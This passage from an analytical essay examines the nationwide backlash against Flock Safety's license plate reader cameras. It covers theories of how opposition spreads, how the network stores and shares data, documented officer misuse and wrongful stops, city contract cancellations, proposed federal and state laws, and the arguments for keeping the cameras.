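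The effect is limited because people often adjust their beliefs only partway, and some actions stay difficult even when people know that others agree with them. In one study Miller reviews, men learned that other men approved of supporting women against sexism but still didn't step in, although seeing someone else do so appeared to make them more comfortable with it. Voting is much easier than confronting someone. If pluralistic ignorance had held back opponents of plate readers, then once it ends they should first sign petitions and vote, and only later argue with the police chief at a meeting.

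Protests can also mislead people about what their neighbors think. Students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal people on campus were the most vocal. A packed council meeting could likewise make opponents of plate readers seem more numerous than they are. To show that pluralistic ignorance existed before the backlash, researchers would need surveys from that time that asked residents what they thought of the cameras and what they believed their neighbors thought. Miller warns that researchers mostly use the concept to explain events after the fact and rarely to predict them.

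Visible protest can embolden people even when they hold no mistaken beliefs, by making it safer or more worthwhile to join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which Selinger and Ramjee don't cite in their passage on how resistance spreads. In the model, each person joins once enough others have acted that the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. That number of others is the person's threshold.

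Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 protests first, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still protest, but nobody else would join after seeing only one protester. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

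A little more attention could restart the cascade. Suppose a news story lowers every threshold above zero by one. The two people with threshold 2 now have threshold 1, so they join the first protester. Those three bring in two more, and again all 100 end up protesting. De Dora and Villegas Bravo mention a Florida man who became famous online for sitting next to a Flock camera with a homemade sign to block its view. In this model, whether his protest grows into a movement may depend on one or two other people.

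Real people have more complicated motives, and they don't all see each other's protests. But the model shows why the size of the backlash is a poor measure of how far opinion has moved. Two towns with almost the same opinions could have very different levels of protest, and so could one town in two different years.

### What tips the balance

Research on habituation suggests that exposure makes people comfortable with cameras, so opposition should fall as cameras multiply. But according to the essay, visible hardware alarms people, in which case more cameras should increase opposition. Whether opposition rises or falls must therefore depend on something besides the number of cameras.

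The speed of change could turn tolerance into resistance. People may adjust to a few cameras a year but notice when dozens appear in one summer. Flock's cameras now cover more than 5,000 communities, according to Fortune (2026), but the published counts are too rough to show whether growth sped up before the backlash. Sudden change also isn't enough on its own. Clearview AI's face database came as a shock in 2020, and hundreds of law enforcement agencies now use it.

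A company's name may matter more, because a familiar name connects incidents in different towns and gives campaigners a target. Crawford recalls that plate readers spread through most American cities for years with little objection, and that the controversy seemed forgotten until one vendor, Flock, revived it. *How Flock became public enemy No. 1* (2026), an opinion piece by the activist Evan Greer in The Salt Lake Tribune, presents the backlash as the success of a campaign. If so, activists created some of the attention that the essay treats as the driving force. But a well-known name can't be essential, because residents have also fought data centers whose developers tried to keep their plans quiet.

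Known victims make the harm concrete. The Flaw describes how officers responding to a plate reader alert set a police dog on a driver named Upchurch and arrested him. He was not convicted, but he lost his job and his home. According to Fortune, authorities in Florida arrested an officer in August 2026 for allegedly looking up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of more than once a day.

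The Florida case also shows why the backlash is hard to explain by pointing to victims. The alleged searches went on for almost two years before the arrest, and by then cities had been ending Flock contracts for more than a year, so the arrest can't have started the backlash. The backlash may have made such cases more likely to be discovered, because reporters and auditors look harder at a system that people are arguing about.

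Of the four explanations, the presence of an official who can say no has the best support. It fits the experiments on speed limits and applies to both Flock cameras and data centers, which usually need local approval. It explains the target of people's anger better than the timing.

### Is salience a cause or a description?

Selinger and Ramjee define the salience of technologies as the "heightened level of visibility that makes people less willing to tolerate their harms", so salience reduces tolerance by definition. If a technology became highly visible and people still tolerated it, Selinger and Ramjee could say that it hadn't become salient. They list delayed data centers, vandalized cameras and canceled contracts as results of salience. If those events are also the evidence that salience rose, the explanation is circular.

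The argument isn't hopelessly circular, because the essay also points to things that researchers could measure separately, such as the spread of cameras and the documented cases of abuse. What it needs is a measure of attention that doesn't count opposition. There are at least three:

- **News volume.** Researchers could count stories about plate readers in each town's local press, leaving out coverage of protests and council fights. They should count stories about misuse separately from stories about solved crimes, since a camera that helps catch a killer makes the system more visible too.
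- **Searches.** Search data by region would show when people became curious about Flock. It wouldn't show whether they were for or against the cameras, which is an advantage here, but a council fight can itself send people to a search engine.
- **Issue-importance polls.** Pollsters could ask residents to name the most important issues in their town without mentioning cameras. A later question could ask whether they support them. This would separate attention from opposition most cleanly, but few towns have regular polls.

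Timing matters with all three. If salience drives the backlash, attention should rise before opposition does, and more so in towns that later cancel their contracts. If attention rises only after people start protesting, it is mostly a result of the backlash, though it could still help the protests spread.

Contract renewals could help researchers separate the effect of attention from the effect of having a chance to act. Many renewal dates were fixed before the controversy began, so they don't depend on how angry residents are. Researchers could compare towns with similar news coverage, with and without upcoming renewals. If opposition grew equally in both groups, attention would look like the main cause. If it grew mostly where a vote was near, the essay would have left out an important part of the explanation, the chance to act.

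## How Flock's camera network works and what was revealed about it

Most Flock cameras are small devices on poles, and many run on solar power. A driver who notices one can tell little except that a camera is there. Most of what people later objected to happens after the camera transmits the photograph.

### One car through the system

When a vehicle passes a camera that a town's police department leases from Flock, the camera photographs the vehicle and its surroundings. Software reads the plate and records what Flock calls a "vehicle signature", which covers the make, model, color and distinguishing features such as a bike rack or bumper sticker. Police can then search for a gray pickup truck with a bike rack even if a witness didn't catch the plate.

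The camera uploads all this to Flock's cloud system, which checks the plate against hot lists. Police can upload their own lists and, according to De Dora and Villegas Bravo, keep "safe lists" of cars to ignore. If the plate matches a hot list, officers get an alert and may go looking for the truck. If it doesn't, the record stays in the database. The default retention period was 30 days until August 2026 and is now seven days.

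During that time, an officer can type in the plate and see where and when cameras recorded the truck. The officer may work for the town or for a department a thousand miles away, because Flock's customers can share their data with one another. Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* describes an officer in Oklahoma who entered a California plate and got back about 50 records of where the car had been. A federal court held that this was a search requiring a warrant, but another court has ruled the other way. Orin Kerr argues that, to be coherent, judges must treat the use of Flock cameras on public roads as either always a search or never one. He says that if the answer depended on how many cameras a town had, police would stay just under the limit.

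Flock says that it doesn't run a single national database, and that each customer owns its data and decides whether to share it. This makes little difference to drivers if thousands of departments share their records, because an officer who searches all of them at once learns about as much as they would from a national database.

An audit log records who ran each search, when, what they searched for, and the reason the officer entered. A search that extends to other departments' cameras also appears in those departments' logs. Residents have obtained many of these logs through public records requests.

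### Searching without a plate

Besides plate searches, which look for a particular car, Flock has a text search called FreeForm that searches for vehicles by description. An officer can type something like "red pick up truck", and the system looks through the stored images for vehicles that fit.

Police use a plate number to find out where a particular car went, but they can search by description without having anyone in mind, to find out who fits. This helps when a witness remembers only a roof rack, but it also lets police search for almost anything a camera can photograph. Laperruque cites the news site 404 Media's reporting that police regularly use FreeForm to look for people, and he points to documented searches for Trump flags and bumper stickers. Police have also used Flock's network to search for people by race, according to Salon (2026).

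A driver with a political bumper sticker wants other people to read it, but she probably doesn't expect police to be able to list every car in the county that has the same one. Before text search, obscurity protected her because compiling that list would have taken too much labor.

Flock says it doesn't use facial recognition, but police can download footage and run it through their own face recognition software. De Dora and Villegas Bravo report that Flock's Condor video system can zoom in on people and track motion, and that a newer product, OS Investigate, reportedly uses AI to identify drivers and to track vehicles by their patterns of movement. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) reports that footage of pedestrians and footage from drones also end up in searchable databases that both police and private customers can use. Flock no longer sells only license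 plate readers, and what a particular town has depends on which products it bought.

### How much the cameras record

Rawlins-Wilson points out in *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) that no official count exists. The latest figure comes from the company, which told Axios that it had more than 120,000 cameras (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 17 August 2026). Seven weeks earlier, Popa had put the number at more than 100,000 in *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (2026).

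More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock, according to a company figure from August (NPR, cited in Kuo, 2026, *Gouging the Eyes of Big Brother*). A Washington Post investigation carried that month by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the network covers more than 6,000 communities and makes 20 billion plate scans a month. If all 120,000 cameras contribute, each scans about 5,500 plates a day. The United States has a little under 300 million registered vehicles, so the average vehicle would be scanned about 70 times a month. Cars in cities with many cameras must be scanned far more often, and many rural cars hardly at all.

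If a driver passes eight cameras on the way to work and eight on the way home every day, the system records her car 16 times a day. An officer who looks her up would find 480 records if the system keeps them for 30 days, or 112 if it keeps them for seven.

Norfolk, Virginia's 176 Flock cameras recorded a retired veteran 526 times between mid-February and early July 2025, or about four times a day, according to a court filing quoted in *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025). They recorded another driver, who joined him in suing the city, 849 times in roughly the same period. Police had no warrant out for either of them. A court has since upheld Norfolk's program, and the plaintiffs said in January 2026 that they would appeal.

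Cutting the retention period from 30 days to seven removes 77% of the imaginary driver's records, but a week of records can still show where she works and when she leaves home. The cut removes unusual trips, such as a visit to a clinic three weeks ago. But an officer who looks her up every week and saves the results can still build a complete history for as long as he likes. The shorter period therefore protects people best against an investigator who becomes interested in them late, and hardly at all against someone who follows them continuously. It doesn't affect hot-list alerts, because the system checks each plate as the car goes by.

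### Federal agencies and immigration searches

In August 2025, the Illinois secretary of state announced that an audit had found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a federal agency, had accessed the state's license plate data in violation of Illinois law. CBP had been using the network through a pilot program with Flock. Flock said the pilot was meant to help fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. The Institute for Justice (2025) reported on 28 August that the company had then paused federal access to its cameras.

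Federal agencies have also obtained plate data without any arrangement with Flock. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm that is suing Norfolk and San Jose over their plate readers, records incidents in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). According to one entry, the federal immigration searches in Richmond, Virginia, were possible because the administrator of the city's plate reader system had given access to an analyst at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms. In Louisville, a detective shared his Flock login with a Drug Enforcement Administration agent. Out-of-state authorities searched San Francisco's plate data more than 1.6 million times, including some searches for immigration enforcement, which California law forbids.

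Flock's cameras can flag a car without anyone searching for it. According to the Institute for Justice, the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that police in Sparks, Nevada, receive hot-list alerts for "immigration violation" from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Sparks department's policy prohibits using Flock for immigration enforcement, but if ICE's entries are on the hot list, the cameras flag those cars automatically.

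Several of Flock's customers didn't know who had access to their data, which weakens the company's general answer that customers control who sees it. A resident of Pflugerville, Texas, found through an open records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data, and the city then shut down and covered its cameras. Authorities in Story County, Iowa, discovered that other police agencies had obtained access without permission. California DSA's *Rolling Back Surveillance Capitalism* alleges that Flock switched on a nationwide lookup tool in California without telling local agencies. California DSA is a socialist group campaigning against the cameras, so its account of Flock's conduct needs some caution, but the Texas and Iowa cases make the basic complaint plausible.

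CBP also uses plate data for more than looking up particular cars. Laperruque describes a system in which AI software analyzes driving patterns and flags some as suspicious so that officers can pull the drivers over. The Associated Press, which uncovered the program, found that it had led to stops, searches and some arrests. A driver might attract attention by taking a back road or traveling at an odd hour. Laperruque notes that Flock's seven-day retention period would not affect this use.

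### The Texas abortion search

In May 2025, an officer at the Johnson County sheriff's office in Texas searched 83,000 Flock cameras nationwide for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. The Institute for Justice says the search was made at the request of her abusive partner. It was discovered through audit logs, where the officer had given an abortion as the reason.

The sheriff's office called the search a welfare check, and Flock defended that explanation. Internal records contradicted it, according to *Officers Stalking Partners and Exes*, a page on an anonymous campaign site. That is a weak source, but the reason logged for the search also makes it hard to believe that the woman's welfare was the only concern. An officer could have been both worried about her safety and investigating her.

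The search alarmed people outside Texas because it included cameras in states where abortion is legal. A town in one of those states might share its data with Texas police to help catch car thieves, and Texas officers could then use the same access for an investigation that the town's own laws wouldn't permit. Agreeing to share with a department doesn't mean agreeing to each of its searches, so Flock's point that each customer chooses whether to share doesn't answer this concern.

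### Officers who tracked people they knew

The Washington Post investigation found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 law enforcement officers of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 of these cases, police and prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, their exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Officers used Flock in 46 of the 50 cases, which may reflect the company's market share as much as its safeguards.

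In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts for allegedly looking up his ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances more than 10,000 times. A deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces more than 400 charges over an alleged 6,000 illegal searches. Others no longer worked for the police. *Cops left the force. They kept tracking people* (MacMillan, Harwell and Schaffer, 2026) describes an investigator in Georgia who left a sheriff's office in 2021, kept his login and searched the system more than 60 times over the next five years. After a tip, police arrested him in July 2026 on a charge of stalking his wife. The sheriff's office hadn't regularly audited who had access. Officials have discovered at least 11 cases of unauthorized users getting into Flock databases.

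The Institute for Justice counts more broadly, including wrongful stops and improper data sharing as well as personal misuse. Its announcement, *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), gave a total of more than 140 when the list launched on 12 August 2026. Jarrett's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (2026) reported 170 two weeks later. By mid-October the total had reached 279.

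Many of the new entries concern old conduct that someone had only just looked for, so misuse almost certainly didn't double in two months. A deputy in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. A reporter's inquiry led the sheriff's office to fire him in August 2026. Internal audits uncovered the cases in Hall County, Georgia, and several other places.

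Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in late August, about a third, but its police may be no worse than those elsewhere. Georgia law restricts the use of plate readers to legitimate law enforcement, and its prosecutors charge misuse of a license plate reader system as a separate crime. In a state without such a law, the same search might end in a resignation that nobody reports. The number of known cases depends heavily on where people have looked and what the law treats as an offense, so it doesn't measure how common misuse is.

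The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* acknowledges that Flock and its competitors emphasize their internal safeguards against this kind of misuse. The most important safeguard is the audit log, without which many of these officers would have left no trace. But a log only helps if someone reads it. The Institute for Justice obtained Norfolk's records in its lawsuit and found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", made up nearly a third of the reasons given for 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

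The number of searches makes a full review impractical. Officers searched San Jose's database an average of 15,000 times a day over six months, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each search would need almost 42 hours to review one day's searches. Software can flag an officer who looks up one plate hundreds of times, but it will have trouble detecting one who looks up an ex-wife twice and enters "inv" as the reason.

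The Institute for Justice wants a warrant requirement because audits let an officer search first and perhaps have to explain later, whereas a warrant makes the officer convince a judge beforehand. Flock has chosen to tighten its own controls. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports policy changes in August 2026 and a promise of further safeguards in December.

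### Wrong cars and wrong people

Plate readers can also lead police to stop people who have done nothing wrong, either because the software misreads a plate or because the hot list contains an error. In Morristown, Tennessee, a camera misread the letter O as a zero, and officers held a couple at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter. Police in Colorado repeatedly pulled over three drivers because officers had put their plate numbers on a hot list by mistake.

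Officers sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a photograph even when the plate reading and the list are correct. Police in Volusia County, Florida, used a Flock image to link an innocent driver's car to a deadly crash, and the driver spent 13 days in jail. In San Diego, a similar mistake in an attempted carjacking case put a driver in jail for nearly a month.

Flock's answer on misreads is that its cameras are 96% accurate. That may sound reassuring, but at 20 billion scans a month, an error rate of 4% would mean 800 million wrong readings. Nearly all of them would do no harm, because a misread plate causes trouble only if the wrong number happens to be on a hot list. Even so, most alerts could be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras scan 100,000 cars, of which 20 are wanted:

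- The software reads 96% of the wanted plates correctly, which produces about 19 genuine alerts.
- It misreads 4% of all plates, or 4,000.
- If one misreading in 100 happens to match a number on a hot list, police get 40 false alerts.

Because wanted cars are so rare, about two-thirds of the alerts are then wrong, even though the software read 96% of the plates correctly. This may help explain a July 2026 news report, listed by the Institute for Justice, that Flock cameras in a California city got the plate wrong 71% of the time. Another headline on the list refers to "bad Flock alerts", so the 71% probably describes alerts rather than all readings. If so, Flock's figure and the city's could both be right, but the city's is the relevant one for drivers whom police pull over.

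An officer can catch many misreadings by comparing the photograph with the plate before making a stop. This check wouldn't have helped the Colorado drivers, whose plates really were on the list.

The public record of these wrongful stops is probably more complete than that of the stalking cases. A woman whose ex-husband looks up her car usually has no way of knowing, but a driver held at gunpoint knows immediately that something has gone wrong and can sue or call a reporter. Two of the people police wrongly stopped in 2026 were automobile journalists driving Range Rover test vehicles. Still, drivers whom police stop briefly and let go may never tell anyone.

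### Seeing the camera and learning about the database

People could become more aware of Flock by noticing its cameras or by learning what police do with the records. Selinger and Ramjee include both in salience, but they emphasize the cameras, which they say alert people to the network behind them.

People can learn very little about a network, however, from seeing a camera on a pole. In Millcreek, Utah, authorities removed a Flock camera from city property because they couldn't determine who had installed it or who had access to its data. Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, had the same trouble with several cameras there. If a local government can't tell who is behind a camera, a passing driver can't either. Selinger and Ramjee themselves write that people feel they have lost the ability to understand who is watching them and for what purposes.

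The cameras were also in place many years before these details became public. According to Truthout, police had deployed older plate readers almost everywhere in the country before Flock's newer models arrived, and Crawford recalls little objection as they spread. Campaigners began to document the network later. Mapping plate readers was already a topic of discussion by November 2024, when Schneier (2024) wrote about it in *Mapping License Plate Scanners in the US*. The Texas abortion search and the Illinois audit followed in 2025, and the Post's investigation of stalking in August 2026. The headline of Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026) fits this timeline.

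The earlier disclosures about immigration and abortion more likely started the opposition than the stalking cases, which probably helped it spread. The stalking cases get much of the attention in accounts of the backlash, and Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding* links its growth to scandals that include police stalking women. But Denver and Austin had turned Flock down in 2025, and protesters rallied outside city hall in Troy, New York, in April 2026, four months before the Post published its count. The order of events can't prove what started the opposition, because other things also changed in 2025, including federal immigration policy.

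The number of cameras was also growing, so the essay's explanation may be partly right. Popa describes poles appearing in people's yards unannounced. In Arkansas, a camera in front of one family's house photographed their driveway and part of their front yard every time a vehicle drove by, until the Institute for Justice persuaded the city to move it. A family in that position has reason to object to the camera without seeing any leaked log. But moving the camera solved only that family's problem and left the network as it was. The disclosures gave people who live nowhere near a camera a reason to object to the whole system.

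Campaigners use the website DeFlock to map camera locations reported by volunteers. The map makes it obvious that the cameras could record an entire trip, even though a driver may pass a dozen of them without thinking about it. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Forbes that DeFlock was a "terroristic organization" and "closer to Antifa than they are anything else", according to Colorado Times Recorder (2026), which considers the mapping plainly protected by the First Amendment. Langley's description seems unjustified for a site that publishes the locations of objects beside public roads.

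Another site, Have I Been Flocked, lets people check whether police have searched for their plates, using search logs that departments have released as public records. Slashdot's *Rogue Police Officers Have Turned Flock's Nationwide Camera Network Into a Stalking*, citing the Post, describes a woman who learned from the site about searches for her and her daughter. A similar discovery led to an investigation of an officer in Berkeley, Illinois, who resigned before it ended. In Pinellas County, Florida, authorities arrested a deputy for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, after journalists noticed odd patterns in the department's audit data.

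The New Republic's *The Nationwide Revolt Against Flock Safety Cameras* describes an activist putting up a yellow sign under a camera to tell passersby that a "private searchable database" has just logged their movements. An elderly man gets out of his pickup truck to read it, looks up at the camera, then back down. He could have seen the camera whenever he drove past, but he needed the sign to learn about the database.

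Much of what people learned about that database came from audit logs, which they could read only because departments released them. If departments stopped releasing the logs, residents would still see the cameras but would hear about far fewer of the searches.

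## The campaign against Flock and the case for the cameras

Campaigners used search logs as evidence and contract expirations as deadlines. Police departments lease Flock's cameras for a fixed term, so an official must periodically decide whether to renew the deal, replace it or let it lapse. Opponents can prepare for that decision instead of having to persuade the city to take up the subject.

### How a city drops Flock

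A local campaign usually runs something like this:

1. Residents file public records requests for the contract, the audit logs and the list of outside agencies that can search the city's cameras.
2. They take what they find to reporters and council members.
3. They fill the public meeting at which the council considers renewal.
4. The council votes, or the city manager or police chief ends the contract without a vote.
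5. The city has the cameras switched off, covered or taken down.

In Austin, city staff withdrew a proposed extension in June 2025 after it met opposition, and the contract expired at the end of the month without a council vote. Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension on 5 May 2025, but the cameras stayed on for the rest of the year. In October, Mayor Mike Johnston extended the arrangement himself for about five months, at no charge to the city.

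Larger cities followed in 2026. The Los Angeles police dropped Flock in July, according to Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026). San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, and the campaign site DeFlock The USA celebrated the reversal on 17 November in *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Chemello's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (2026) attributes the larger cities' change of position to investigations that revealed who was using the data and how. This fits the idea that people objected more to searches of the data than to the cameras themselves.

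In December 2025, by contrast, the council in Oakland, California, voted 7 to 1 for a new two-year Flock contract worth about $2.25 million. The salience explanation doesn't easily account for this vote. Secure Justice, the anti-surveillance group that keeps one of the main counts of canceled contracts, is based in Oakland, and few councils are likely to have heard the objections in more detail. But crime was also a pressing issue there, and when two salient issues favor opposite votes, salience alone isn't enough to predict the outcome.

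### How many have left, and how many remain

At least four organizations have published counts of different things. The American Civil Liberties Union's figure comes from Curl's article, and Secure Justice's comes from TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

| Who counted | When | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nation | April 2026 | More than 30 | Cities, since the start of 2025 |
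| American Civil Liberties Union | July 2026 | More than 55 | Localities, over the past year |
| Secure Justice | End of August 2026 | 214 | Cities and counties, since 2021 |
| DeFlock | Late September 2026 | More than 130 | Cities in 20 states |

The DeFlock total is lower than the Secure Justice total from a month earlier, so the totals depend on what each group counts. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as terminations. Its total could therefore include a city that suspended its cameras for two months and then turned them back on, as well as a city that removed them. The tracker draws on a spreadsheet that volunteers maintain, and it dates each entry by the vote, the announcement or the news report rather than the day the cameras were turned off.

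Secure Justice has recorded 214 places that left Flock, 90 of them in August 2026 alone and the other 124 in all the time before that. In August, The Washington Post also published its investigation of officers who stalked people with the system.

Still, most of Flock's customers have stayed. The company says it operates in more than 6,000 communities, according to TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026), so the 214 departures come to about 3.5%. If cities kept leaving at the August rate for a year, 1,080 would go, or 18%. That would be a serious loss for the company, but most of the places that have plate readers now would still have them. These percentages are rough, because a "community" in Flock's figure may not be the same unit as a city or county in Secure Justice's, and they count San Diego the same as a village.

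Ending a police contract doesn't remove all Flock cameras from the roads either, because a council can't cancel a private business's contract. The company supplies nearly 1,000 businesses in addition to more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian.

The layoffs are better evidence that the campaign hurt Flock, though the reported headcounts don't quite match. Primack reported that Flock had about 1,600 employees before the October departures, which cut staff by 18% and should have left about 1,310. But Flock's December notice to Georgia officials, cited by ABC News, lists 391 job cuts out of 1,409 employees. Flock has lost between 36% and 41% of its staff in two months, depending on the starting figure for December.

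The company attributed the cuts to growing more slowly than it expected in 2026. It had raised money in April and had presumably hired for faster expansion. Cancellations are an obvious reason for the shortfall, and Primack connects the cuts to the controversies, but Flock didn't name police misuse as a cause. It called drones its fastest-growing product line. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* describes a company refocusing on drones, "responsible" plate readers and community safety. Flock may therefore end up with fewer cameras on poles and more on drones.

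Some opponents have vandalized Flock cameras rather than wait for a vote. NPR found cases in about 36 states. The vandalism shows how strongly some people feel, but it is poor evidence of how many feel that way, because one person in each state could have done it all. A canceled contract is better evidence of broad opposition because it requires a council majority or an official who answers to a council.

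### Congress and the states

Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation of Flock in August 2026 and held a hearing on 23 September as chair of the Senate's crime and counterterrorism subcommittee. He invited the chief executives of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada. None testified, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026), though Verkada sent information and stressed that it runs no national network.

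Hawley argued that a network holding billions of searchable images threatens both privacy and the presumption of innocence. He also criticized the manufacturers for relying on police departments to catch their own wrongdoers, as Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the panel, wanted to balance privacy and security and said that "Congress needs to lead the way." Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, had seen the cameras help save people in danger in her state and had also seen officers abuse the cameras.

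Lindsey Isaacs of Florida told the senators about her wrongful arrest over a fatal crash. *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that a Flock camera had photographed her car three miles from the site. Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice asked for a warrant requirement for historical location data and for Congress to tie police funding to similar state rules. Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer who has made videos about the cameras, testified that Flock doesn't store its data securely enough and asked for independent security tests. A warrant requirement wouldn't prevent hacking, so lawmakers who share both concerns would need two sets of rules.

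Members of Congress have proposed very different remedies. By August, these included a bipartisan House amendment aimed at plate-reader funding. Roll Call describes four House bills, and *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) covers the two Senate proposals that followed the hearing.

| Sponsor | Main effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| Tim Burchett (R-Tenn.) | Federal agencies could not buy or run systems that track people by plate, face or other biometrics |
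| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Ill.) | States would risk some road funding unless they banned plate readers, except for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people |
| Thomas Massie (R-Ky.) | No federal money for the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security |
| Keith Self (R-Texas) | Limits on federal money, and a warrant for federal use of local Flock data except in emergencies |
| Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) | Plate readers stay, with a 10-day limit on retention, audits and a ban on selling data |
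| Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.), Jeff Merkley (D-Ore.) and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D-N.Y.) | No federal use, no federal funding for states that deploy the cameras, and a right to sue the federal government |

Hawley called Flock "a nightmare for individual liberties", as Zeff (2026) reported in *Josh Hawley bill would keep drivers' Flock data from being sold*, but his bill is the mildest of the six. It would require officers to complete a written approval process before each search and supervisors to audit searches routinely. It would also shield driver data from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hawley and Sanders Introduce Separate Bills to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). There is a good reason for this exemption, which would prevent a stalker from requesting his ex-wife's travel history. But residents and reporters discovered much of the misuse through search logs,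 and if "driver data" includes the plates in those logs, the bill could make misuse harder to find.

Another difficulty is deciding how broad a ban should be. *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement* (King, 2026) describes a bill from late October that would withhold federal money from municipalities that spend federal funds on Flock cameras, red-light cameras or speed cameras. In *Could Congress's Anti-Flock Surveillance Bill Ban Automated Traffic Enforcement, Too?*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts that question to street-safety organizers. A speed camera can be set to photograph only drivers who break the limit, while a plate reader records everyone. A law that ignores this difference could turn people who want slower traffic against a privacy measure they might otherwise support.

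None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

States have gone further, although unevenly. New Hampshire has long required police to delete a reading within minutes unless it matches a wanted plate, and since July 2025 Virginia has required deletion after 21 days in most cases. Pennsylvania still had no rules on plate readers in October 2026, when its House passed a bill to create them. The bill had overwhelming support from both parties, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania State House passes bill on license plate readers* (2026). Opponents said it would hinder police work. The bill still needed the state Senate's approval, and Pennsylvania bills that haven't passed by the end of November in an election year lapse.

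A state law isn't enough without enforcement. Illinois and California both restricted the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, and outside agencies searched it anyway. But a state law covers every vendor and every town, and it stays in force when a council changes its mind, so a single state law may matter more than dozens of canceled contracts.

### The case for the cameras

People use cars to commit many crimes and to leave the scene of many more, and often the car is all that a witness remembers. Without plate readers, police looking for a gray pickup have to stop a lot of innocent people who drive one. A plate number or a good photograph lets them look for one specific truck. On this view, a well-run camera network could reduce police intrusion by giving officers better grounds for stops.

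Police departments can also point to particular cases in which they say Flock helped them find stolen cars and missing children. De Dora and Villegas Bravo link to news reports of arrests, including ones over a rape in Decatur County and a series of shootings into homes in Fort Wayne. For the families involved, the benefit is immediate and concrete. When Flock announced the December layoffs, its founders wrote that "every day we hear a thank you from a victim of a crime."

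In August 2026, several writers on the right defended Flock, including a Manhattan Institute fellow in The Atlantic and a contributor to The Free Press. According to Laperruque, who opposes the cameras, they presented Flock as a vital tool against crime and gave the privacy objections little weight. But a defender can take privacy seriously and consistently believe that officers have abused the system, that some of them belong in prison, and that a city is still better off with it. People reason this way about police cars and guns, which officers also misuse.

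The opposing sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Whitney told the Senate that his proposed restrictions wouldn't stop police from "finding a missing child or a stolen car", and Krishnamoorthi's bill exempts both. To find a car already on a hot list, police need the cameras to check each plate as it passes, but they don't need a month of everyone's movements. The two sides disagree about the stored records of people whom nobody suspected when they drove by.

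If someone discovers a body two weeks after a killing, police can't go back and photograph the cars that were on the street that night, but they can search stored records. This is the best argument for long retention, and privacy advocates should admit that a short limit will sometimes deprive investigators of a lead. Under a warrant requirement, a judge would first check whether the police have a killing to investigate.

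Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has made a weaker case for the cameras. Stanley recounts that in a December email to police customers, Langley wrote that they and Flock were "under coordinated attack" by activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness." Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, who had not complained of any attack, replied that residents were raising concerns about how police might use the data, and that this was "democracy in action." Charlottesville's police chief replied similarly.

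Langley has since softened his tone, saying that he supports state regulation and respects criticism from privacy groups. The company now argues that much of the backlash comes from misunderstandings about how its technology works, and some of it surely does. But the cities that learned from their own logs that outside agencies had been searching their cameras were not misunderstanding the technology. Langley also passed up a chance to correct the record under oath in September.

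### Does crime fall?

A list of solved cases can't show whether plate readers reduce crime, or even how many cases are solved because of them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that police searched Flock for 30 of the burglaries they solved in a year. If they would have solved 25 of those anyway through fingerprints or witnesses, only five were solved because of the cameras. A department that reported all 30 as "solved with Flock" would be telling the truth but overstating the cameras' effect sixfold.

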